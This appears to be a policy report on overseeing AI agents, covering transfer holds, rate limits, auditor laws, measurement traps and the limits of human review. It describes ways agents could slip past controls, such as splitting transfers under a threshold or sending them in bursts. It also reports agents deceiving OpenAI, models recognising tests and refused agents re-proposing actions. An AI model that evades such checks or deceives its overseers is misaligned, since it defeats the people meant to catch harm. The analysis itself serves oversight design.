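Even if the employee can keep up on average, they can check only ten transfers before the half-hour is up if all 12 arrive at once. The bank has to decide in advance whether the other two go out anyway or wait for approval. If they go out, a faulty or hijacked agent could get large transfers past the employee by sending them in a burst. Waiting is safer when the bank cannot recover the money.

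The largest transfers in an hour also cannot be identified until the hour is over, so the software would need a fixed threshold, such as the amount that only 2 per cent of last month's transfers exceeded. If the threshold is €50,000, the agent could avoid the hold by splitting €200,000 into five transfers of €40,000. The bank can prevent this with a rate limit, such as requiring approval once the agent has sent €50,000 to the same recipient within an hour.

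Rate limits also restrict how much can go wrong before anyone reacts. If employees take 20 minutes to notice a fault, an agent making 600 transfers an hour will have made 200 by then. A cap of 60 an hour would reduce that to 20, but it would also stop nine-tenths of the agent's normal work.

OpenAI now applies a similar idea to its own models. Fortune reports that new monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and trigger an automatic pause if staff cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic says it has built a similar tool. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, an agent swarm could take about 80 actions in half an hour, compared with thousands over several days. The automatic pause helps when nobody responds or nobody can decide, but not when staff wrongly clear an alert, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June.

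### Rivals who keep going

Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. They might all be safer if they all slowed down, but each has a reason to keep going whatever the others do. Rodriguez explains that each week a company holds back, its rivals can win over customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own.

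This is a good reason to doubt voluntary pauses, but it is also the usual reason for having a law, because a rule that binds every developer removes most of the advantage of going first. Few companies are involved, too. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies dominate progress at the frontier, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei's September proposal.

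US President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

Amodei's own policy towards China makes an agreement harder to reach. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment so that China does not overtake the United States during a slowdown. If the restrictions work, American companies can slow down for a while without falling behind, even if there is no agreement. But the restrictions also give China a reason to see talk of safety as a cover for competition.

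Trump's refusal makes a federal slowdown unlikely for now. His administration could still stop individual models, as it did in June when the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend access to its newest ones. It has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is far less than a limit on the speed of AI development but could make later talks easier. Banks can also delay their largest transfers without the president's permission.

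Catanzano's objection that slowing agents defeats their purpose is stronger for a company under attack than for the bank. When Hugging Face used AI to trace the intrusion, a 30-minute hold on each step would have helped the intruders. The company could still let its AI read logs at full speed and apply the hold only to drastic actions, such as shutting down a service that customers depend on.

### Whether the companies mean it

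Some critics think companies call for restraint mainly to look responsible. The Next Web compares Anthropic's warnings with its conduct over six months in 2026. In that time, the company called for a coordinated slowdown, released a powerful model it had previously withheld, and filed to go public.

Tech Trenches makes the same charge about the November delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, and the company had already mentioned a delay in its share prospectus in October. It also kept releasing models, one ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more ten days before the company went public. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

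Some evidence supports the other side. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did make some change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Amodei says the company gave up a significant part of its lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Infobae criticised his September essay because Anthropic had promised to let outsiders watch but had not promised to slow down alone. Anthropic says it has since slowed down alone, although its 14-day wait is far shorter than the one Amodei recommends for the industry.

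Outsiders cannot determine Anthropic's motives, but for safety the motives matter less than the delay itself. A company that postpones training to impress investors still delays it, and a sincere company may restart too early. An outside evaluator with access to the training schedule could at least confirm the dates, but Anthropic alone judges when its safeguards are good enough to resume.

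## New institutions: auditors, embedded evaluators and conditional rules

If a developer should not be the only judge of its own safeguards, someone outside the company has to assess them too. Civil servants could do this, but the EU's AI Office pays its technical staff far less than private evaluators pay theirs. Several proposals therefore have private experts do the checks under state supervision. Another proposal would make companies comply with a rule only once AI has made compliance cheap.

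### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed the most ambitious of these schemes in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Applied to self-driving cars, it would work roughly like this:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods are likely to achieve the outcome.
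3. Each car company must hire a licensed regulator, but may choose which one.
4. The private regulator writes the detailed rules and checks that its clients follow them.
5. The government watches the results and can withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients miss the target.

The regulators compete for clients, so each has a reason to look for cheaper and less intrusive ways of reaching the target. One regulator might replace yearly inspections with a runtime control in every car, without waiting for a legislature to permit it. Slow lawmaking then does less damage, because lawmakers only have to revisit the target.

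The scheme works only if the government can tell whether a regulator's clients are meeting the target, which it can do with cars. If the target is one serious accident per million miles and the clients' cars drive 50 million miles, the government should expect about 50 accidents, and 90 would be strong evidence of lax regulation.

Catastrophes are too rare for a government to judge regulators by their results. Suppose the target is a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, and a careless regulator lets the risk rise to 1 in 100. There is still a 90 per cent chance that ten years pass without a catastrophe (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). If that happens, the careless regulator looks as good as a careful one and is probably cheaper. The government would have to judge regulators by their tests and procedures instead, which takes the expertise it was hoping to buy.

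### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

California considered something close to a regulatory market in a bill whose drafts CalMatters collects in *SB 813* (2026). Under the plan, the state's attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. These organizations would have certified AI models and withdrawn the certificate from any model that fell short.

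Certification was voluntary, but if a certified model injured somebody, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut.

The bill lost both the private regulators and the legal protection before it passed. The text the governor approved on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one. If a developer does, and somebody later sues over harm, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

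The enacted law also has no safety target; the agency decides which auditors qualify but does not define what makes a model safe. A draft from the summer would have had a new commission write both minimum and advanced safety standards for AI systems, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026).

Dropping the legal protection was defensible. A certificate based on a poor test could have defeated a deserving claim and weakened liability as a deterrent. But the legislature removed that incentive without requiring developers to use the auditors California is about to designate, so they have little reason to do so.

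A companion law regulates the auditors' conduct. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 auditors must join a public register before they sell or carry out an audit of the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. They may not assess a system they helped to build, or assign anyone who worked on the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months. Their reports must list any evidence they could not obtain, because a company can shape an audit by deciding what to show. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the register after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem.

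An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. The enacted law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company afterward could still let that influence the report.

Neither law requires anyone to commission an audit, but both prepare for laws that would. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted by MLex (2026), expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

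### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois went further with SB 315, which is the first American law to make large AI developers hire outside auditors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies this duty to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

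From January 2028, each of these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

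Every year an independent auditor checks whether the company has complied. The auditor may see unredacted versions of all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. The company must publish the report within 30 days, but may first redact trade secrets and security details. The copy it sends to the attorney general is also redacted.

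The Act lists ten topics that the framework must cover, such as how the company sets danger thresholds and protects its models from theft, but it lets the company decide what the thresholds are. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model's hacking ability with a particular benchmark, and the benchmark is too easy to separate a dangerous model from a harmless one. If the company runs it every time, an auditor can truthfully report that the company kept its promise.

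Anthropic has itself proposed a stronger role for outsiders. Its June 2026 framework, quoted in the Assembly Committee's analysis, would give evaluators access to a developer's most capable models and have them publish their own view of how dangerous those models are. Evaluators could also criticise the developer's redactions. Amodei wanted unsafe models kept off the market, as the Federal Aviation Administration does with unsafe aircraft, but in Illinois a bad audit does not by itself stop a release.

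The penalties are modest. The Daily Herald reports that only the attorney general can seek them, up to $3 million per violation, which is 0.6 per cent of revenue for the smallest company covered. It adds that lawmakers moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and clarified who may act as an auditor, partly in response to concerns from Anthropic.

A yearly audit is also slow. If the task-horizon trend continued, models' task horizons would grow eightfold between audits. Other parts of the Act work faster. Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, and normally send the state a quarterly summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. Employees may notice things that nobody shows the auditor, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an anonymous channel through which they can raise concerns,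 with quarterly summaries for directors.

The 72-hour duty would probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. To apply it, the attorney general would have had to argue that the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The quarterly summaries fit the attack better, because the agents were running inside OpenAI.

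### An industry body modelled on FINRA

American brokers must join FINRA, the model for Hassabis's proposal, before they can deal with the public. Its staff write rules, inspect members, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves the rules and hears appeals. Members' fees fund FINRA, so a similar body for AI could match private salaries. It could probably also change a rule much faster than Congress can.

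Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA works only because of the law behind it. Expulsion is the clearest example. A broker whom FINRA expels is largely out of business, but an AI company expelled by a similar body for AI could carry on as before unless a statute reserved frontier development for members.

Another difficulty is the small number of frontier developers. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it is hard for one to dominate. A frontier AI body might have half a dozen, each helping to write rules for its direct rivals. They could agree on a standard that newcomers cannot afford to meet, or quietly avoid finding fault with one another. A public agency with the power to reject their rules could guard against both, so the proposal would mainly help an agency use its time well, not replace it.

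### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Embedded evaluators, the first step in Amodei's September plan, can watch unreleased models, which helps with the testing gap. An outsider who saw the 27 June alert at OpenAI might also have asked why staff let the ExploitGym run continue.

Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Both companies have already given outsiders some access, but it has been limited. METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, starting a month before Anthropic made its commitment, and Anthropic kept most of the best evidence out of the published results. METR could at least tell the public that evidence had been withheld, which is one of the freedoms Anthropic's June framework would guarantee. At OpenAI, outside investigators examined the Hugging Face attack from within the company, but they were investigating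 a past incident and did so before Altman's pledge.

These evaluators have no power to stop anything, and the companies can end the arrangement. Very few people can do the work, too. Placing four evaluators at each of five companies would require 20 people, equal to two-thirds of METR's staff in late 2025.

The White House accord of 29 September is another voluntary promise, signed by President Trump with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. The auditor clause commits more companies to outside checking than the embedding pledges do. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that dismissed a critical auditor would face embarrassment at most.

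| Arrangement | Who sets the goal | Who checks | How it can change | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | Government | Licensed private regulators | Regulators can change their methods at any time | The regulator can lose its licence |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody; the state sets criteria for auditors only | Auditors, if a company hires them | The agency can revise its criteria without a new law | The auditor can lose its status |
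| SB 315 | The developer, on topics the Act lists | An auditor the developer chooses and pays | The developer can rewrite its framework, but must publish its reasons within 30 days | A civil penalty |
| FINRA-style body | Its members, ideally with an agency's approval | The body's own staff | By a new rule of the body | A fine or expulsion, if a law backs it |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | Outside experts | By agreement with the developer | Public criticism |
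| White House accord | The signatories | An external auditor | The signatories can leave | No legal penalty |

### Rules that wait until compliance is cheap

Legislators who fear regulating AI too early could pass a law now that takes effect later. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule applies only once AI can do most of the compliance work at an acceptable price. The two generally take opposite sides on how strictly to regulate AI, and they offer the trigger as something both sides could accept.

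They expect AI systems to run safety tests on other models, watch for security incidents, compile transparency reports and correspond with regulators. Some duties will stay expensive because AI cannot shorten a compulsory six-month wait or stand guard at a data centre.

Their example is a law against exporting, without permission, the parameters of any AI model that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Human experts do most of this testing today, which a large company can afford and a small one may not. The law would therefore take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determines that an automated test:

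- can tell whether the law covers a given model;
- wrongly flags no more than 1 per cent of the models that the law does not cover;
- misses no more than 1 per cent of the models that it does cover;
- is available to every affected company on fair terms for at most $10,000 per model;
- produces a summary that people can easily review.

Suppose the legislature passes this law in 2027, when a good enough automated test costs $80,000 per model, and the price halves every year. By 2030, when the law takes effect, the test costs $10,000. A small developer that tests three models a year then pays $30,000, compared with $240,000 if the law had applied immediately.

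But if a model that can help untrained people make pathogens appears in 2028, the public goes two years without the rule. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge this risk. The price of a test and the danger of a model depend on different kinds of progress, so the test may not become cheap before a dangerous model appears.

The trigger also depends on whoever certifies it. The limit on missed models is stated precisely but is nearly impossible to verify. To be 95 per cent confident that a test misses fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous models, an official would have to try it on about 300 of them without a miss. Nobody has 300 models that can help a novice build a pathogen, and making them would be dangerous. A reluctant Secretary of Commerce, serving a president who may not want the rule, could cite this uncertainty to delay certification for years after the price had fallen.

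Developers might also cause delay. The companies best able to build the test include some that the law would bind, and one of them could keep the law from taking effect by charging $10,500 for the test. O'Keefe and Frazier reply that the prospect of a trigger creates a market for compliance tools. Independent vendors would press for certification because they would profit once the law took effect, but their largest future customers would oppose it.

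A backstop date would remove most of this incentive. If the law took effect in January 2030 regardless of the cost of testing, a developer would gain nothing from delay after that date and would benefit from cheap tests. The state could subsidise tests for small companies, as O'Keefe and Frazier already suggest.

They also raise a problem that a backstop does not solve. Someone could train a model to engineer pathogens by using the test as a reward signal, so that the model learned whatever raised its danger rating on the test. That is a reason to restrict access to the test, but the trigger requires the test to be available to every affected company.

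### Auditors who depend on their clients

A private auditor can come to serve the companies it is meant to check, which political scientists call capture. Credit-rating agencies are the standard example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that sold mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them, and a bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could go to another. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

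Regulation had increased the demand for ratings without improving them. Financial rules treated highly rated securities as safer, so sellers needed high ratings whether or not they were accurate. A law requiring AI developers to hire auditors could similarly create demand from developers who only want a signature, whether or not the audit is accurate.

Illinois and California both forbid auditors to accept a fee that depends on their findings. This rules out the most direct way to buy a favourable report, but a developer in Illinois can still choose a different auditor the next year. If an audit firm has only five possible clients in the country, it knows while writing a report that losing the client would mean losing a fifth of its market.

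Defenders of private auditing can reply that the rating agencies operated with very little supervision. Congress gave the SEC explicit authority over them only in 2006, and barred it from regulating their methods. A state could do better by assigning auditors to developers and paying the auditors from a levy. Illinois would not have to change much, since large developers must already pay fees towards the cost of administering the Act, according to the Daily Herald.

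The state would also need to find bad audits before a disaster reveals them. Under AB 1405, California can investigate reports of misconduct, but the law does not call for routine checks of finished audits. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board that inspects the auditors of public companies and re-examines a selection of their work. A similar board for AI would need only a small staff, because there would be few audits to inspect. Capture is a strong objection to letting developers pick their auditors, but a much weaker one if the state assigns and inspects them.

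### The measurement trap

A test can mislead even an honest auditor. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, applies the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that once people know how they will be assessed, they start to improve the measure instead of the thing it stands for. Volkswagen did this deliberately, with software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test.

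Gasser and colleagues think AI makes the trap worse because a model can adapt to a test without anyone telling it to. OpenAI's Astra often recognised tests, which supports their view. But they overstate how quickly models adapt when they write that a model incorporates an evaluation's lessons during the evaluation. A model can behave differently when it recognises a test, but its parameters usually change only when a developer trains it again. An auditor can therefore ask which tests the developer used in training and choose others.

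Gasser and colleagues' main remedy is to check the tests as well as the models. Every benchmark would have a sunset clause and lapse unless someone showed that it still measured what it was supposed to. Several evaluators with different incentives would work in parallel, and overseers would keep a separate score for each risk, since a single total can hide a decline in one score. Gasser and colleagues also want more attention to how models behave after release. In March 2026, a US standards agency found that this kind of monitoring was much less developed than testing before release.

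Sunset clauses have drawbacks. If a benchmark lapses before a replacement is ready, the developer faces no test, and if tests change every year, it is hard to tell whether models are getting safer. It would help to keep the old test in force until evaluators have run both the old and new tests on the same models.

Volkswagen's cheating came to light after researchers measured its cars' emissions on the open road, where the software did not detect a test. Embedded evaluators can similarly observe a model outside tests by reading the records of its ordinary work inside the company. Illinois's auditors may request such records only as needed to check compliance, so their access will depend partly on what the developer promised in its own framework.

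## Can people still review fast systems?

Auditors and embedded evaluators learn what an AI system did by reading records of its work, and the records pile up quickly. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026.

### How many reviewers it would take

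The calculation below assumes that a person must check every action those agents take, that each agent takes one action a minute, and that each review takes 30 seconds.

- Actions: 30,000 × 1 = 30,000 a minute.
- Reviewing time: 30,000 × 0.5 = 15,000 minutes of work for every minute that passes.
- Reviewers: 15,000 people checking continuously. If the agents run day and night, somebody has to cover all 168 hours of the week. With 40-hour weeks, that takes 15,000 × 4.2 = 63,000 employees.

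The assumed action rate is about right. Anthropic counted more than a billion agent decisions in August, or roughly 0.75 per agent per minute if both figures cover the same platform. That rate would lower the estimate from 15,000 reviewers to about 11,000. The assumed review time is probably too short, because a reviewer can read a command in 30 seconds but often can't find out what it would do. At five minutes per action, the company would need ten times as many reviewers.

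A developer who supervises a single agent has time to read each request, since the agent takes one action a minute, but may not read them all.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine suggests, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students watched gauges in a simulated flight task, and half of them had an automated aid that usually told them when something needed attention. Students with the aid caught 59 per cent of the events it missed, while students without one caught 97 per cent of those events using the same gauges.

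Experience does not remove the bias. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55 per cent of the time, even though they had the information they needed in front of them.

Ben Green applied findings like these to government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot perform the oversight the policies require. Worse, he argued, the promise of human oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that a particular form of oversight works before relying on it.

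Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination usually did better than either.

Most of the systems in this older work gave a score or a recommendation. Agents ask for permission to act, often dozens of times an hour, so it was unclear whether the same pattern would hold.

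### Approval fatigue

Coding agents such as Claude Code can ask for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. After enough of these requests, people stop paying close attention, which is called approval fatigue. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Anthropic, reports that users accept 93 per cent of requests, and a later Anthropic article puts the figure at 97 per cent.

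A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't paying attention, because most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve most of them too. To measure attention, somebody has to plant a request that the user should refuse.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task without telling them what it was measuring. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. An automated check called auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

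People caught only six commands that the automated check had let through. Together, the two would have stopped 943 commands, so adding human reviewers would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. This fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found, since the reviewers were much worse at the task than the automated check.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers were not protecting their own code. An engineer guarding a company's only customer database would probably refuse more than 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. But low stakes do not explain why the testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Some of that decline may have occurred because people who click quickly reach the fiftieth request sooner.

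Fatigue also leads people to turn off permission requests. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was part of the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

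*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. They may see the finished code as what needs checking, but an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than others did, so warnings alone are unlikely to help. The answers are self-reported, and the sample does not represent developers in general.

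Companies should be careful about treating a long run of approvals as proof that an agent is safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the team merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

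The developers came close to the target after ten months. By then, the number of pull requests had tripled since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

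The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number each reviewer approved without comment doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention, and the extra code got almost none of it.

Yet the company merged about the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that developers later reverted (undid) did not rise. People may have been reviewing many changes that did not need it, with AI reviewers catching most of those that did. Or more defects may have got through but not been found. Developers tend to revert a change when it visibly breaks something, but a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. The merge rate is an even weaker measure of quality, because approval had become easier to get.

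He and colleagues take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out defects or code that is harder to maintain. They also found signs that reviewers were still scrutinising AI-written code. Compared with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were just as likely to get a human review, drew about 9 per cent more comments, and took about 20 per cent longer from the first review to the merge. Human review became sparser because there was more code of every kind to review.

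### Do reviewers become more lenient?

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 reviewers of open-source software who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second half. The reviewers' comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenth of their reviews.

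Better AI code could explain both changes, and Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. But they found that approval was more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the date, which makes improved models a less likely explanation. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. However, they may also have learned which tasks to give an agent, which would have given them good reason to approve more of its work.

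Other studies of open-source code disagree about how closely people look at what AI writes:

- *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI were closed without an explicit review.
- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than human-written ones, though developers also merged agents' work faster.
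- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so a small number of very active contributors may account for it.

The evidence that people review less when there is more code is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are careless with AI-written code in particular.

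### Loss of skill

A reviewer who pays attention can still miss an error through lack of practice. The best-known recent evidence comes from *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. The study looked only at examinations that doctors carried out without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations in the three months after.

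The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics could explain part of the fall. It also did not test whether the doctors had become worse at correcting the AI. Still, a doctor who overlooks more growths without the AI will probably also overlook more of the ones it misses.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how operators get less practice once a machine does the routine work, but still have to take over when something unusual happens, which is when skill matters most.

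In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents make this worse and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to do their own work while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe, and the agent produces plans, logs and explanations faster than anyone can read them.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval as a training signal. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training could teach the next model to write confident summaries that discourage a closer look, making it harder to review.

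One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise a series of actions as they unfold. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn the harder task. Their article argues a position and reports no new experiment, and nobody has shown that the feedback loop occurs in practice. The colonoscopy study did measure a decline, but in spotting growths on a screen, a skill that may not fade at the same rate as reading code or a contract.

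### Better conditions for review

Defenders of human review can answer that most of these studies measure it under bad conditions. A person reviewing the fiftieth one-line request of the afternoon is unlikely to do well. People might do much better if they reviewed fewer actions, had enough time, information and authority, and the system waited for their answer before acting.

Data from Claude Code offer some support for this. Users refuse only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, but they reject 39 per cent of the plans in which the agent explains what it intends to do before starting work. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate shows that they engage with plans but does not establish that they catch dangerous ones.

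The information in the request matters too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that plans and previews of file changes give the reviewer the most information. Most requests in products show only a raw one-line command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine even though the user is approving whatever code the file contains. A request that read "this will delete 4,000 files, and there is no backup" would be much easier to judge.

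*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that logs and reasoning traces can make oversight harder. It suggests that requests should show whether the user could recover from the action.

To have authority over an agent, a user must be able to stop the whole task as well as a single command. When a user refuses a command, agents typically look for another way to do the task. This is useful if the user objected only to a particular file, but if they objected to the whole idea, the agent may propose it again in a different form.

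As they gain experience, some users move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that experienced users grant more autonomy. Wu and colleagues cite usage data showing that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. This may be a sensible use of limited attention, but stepping in comes too late for an action that takes effect at once and can't be undone.

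### Testing the reviewers

Organisations can test whether their reviewers are paying attention by planting known errors in an agent's work, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Airport security software does something similar when it adds images of weapons to X-ray scans. If a reviewer misses too many planted errors, the organisation can give them a break, move them to another task or retrain them. These tests would supply the kind of evidence that Green wanted from governments, and Anthropic's experiment shows that they are practical.

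Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors, and managers could use the results to rank employees instead of improving the process. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers can lead to surveillance and gaming of the measures.

They also suggest having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's, and not assigning reviews to anyone who benefits from an approval. People would regularly do the underlying work without AI to maintain their skills, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. These ideas are reasonable, but they come largely from research on other kinds of automation, and their effect on people who supervise agents still needs testing.

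### Graduated review

Instead of giving every action the same check, an organisation can match the check to the possible harm. Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes three tiers for AI-written code in regulated industries. For a bank, they would work like this:

| Example of a change | What a person does |
|---|---|
| A new threshold for approving credit | Approves the approach before the agent writes the code, and approves the result before the bank uses it |
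| A new screen for mobile transfers | Approves the finished change before customers get it |
| An extra field in an internal log | Nothing, unless monitoring finds a problem |

Software assigns the tier based on whether regulators require human oversight of the function, how directly the change affects customers, whether the bank can undo it, and what data it involves. Kang estimates that this would preserve 84 to 97 per cent of the speed of agentic coding. The estimate comes from a model, not from a trial at a bank, and does not cover how many harmful changes each tier would catch.

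Kang would let a type of task move to a lighter tier after at least 20 consecutive clean deployments, if reviewers reject fewer than 5 per cent of the changes and the compliance department agrees. Twenty clean deployments are weak evidence, because even if 1 in 20 deployments were faulty, there would be a 36 per cent chance of such a run (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The rejection rule is also risky, because inattentive reviewers reject very little. Users who approve 97 per cent of requests would meet it whether or not they had read any of them. Checking whether reviewers catch planted errors would be a better test before the bank relaxes its controls.

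Anthropic selects a much smaller share of agent activity for review inside the company. An automated check screens every agent action before it runs, and in August it blocked about 1 in 47,000, or some 21,000 actions. One employee spending 30 seconds on each could review them all in a month. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes another monitoring system that examines what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most urgent reach a person. Even at an hour per transcript, reviewing those 50 would take little more than one full-time employee.

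These figures show that selective review is feasible with 30,000 agents, but not that the 50 transcripts are the right ones to review. A person never sees a harmful case that the automated systems rank too low, so this kind of human review can only be as good as the software that chooses the cases.

### Sampling

Random sampling can reveal some of what the selection misses, because it includes actions that the software classified as harmless. It works well for common faults. If 1 in 100 of those actions were harmful, a random sample of 300 of them would have a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one harmful action. At 30 seconds each, a person could check all 300 in two and a half hours.

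Rare faults require much larger samples. If 1 in 47,000 actions were harmful, the sample would need about 141,000 actions, or nearly 1,200 hours of checking. The reviewer would also have to recognise the harmful action after many hours of looking at harmless ones. Sampling usually happens after the event, too late to stop the actions it finds. It is most useful for estimating how often an automated check goes wrong, so that the organisation can correct its rules.

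The case for sampling and graduated review rests mostly on arithmetic and design. There is better support for the claim that the alternative, having a person approve everything, works poorly.

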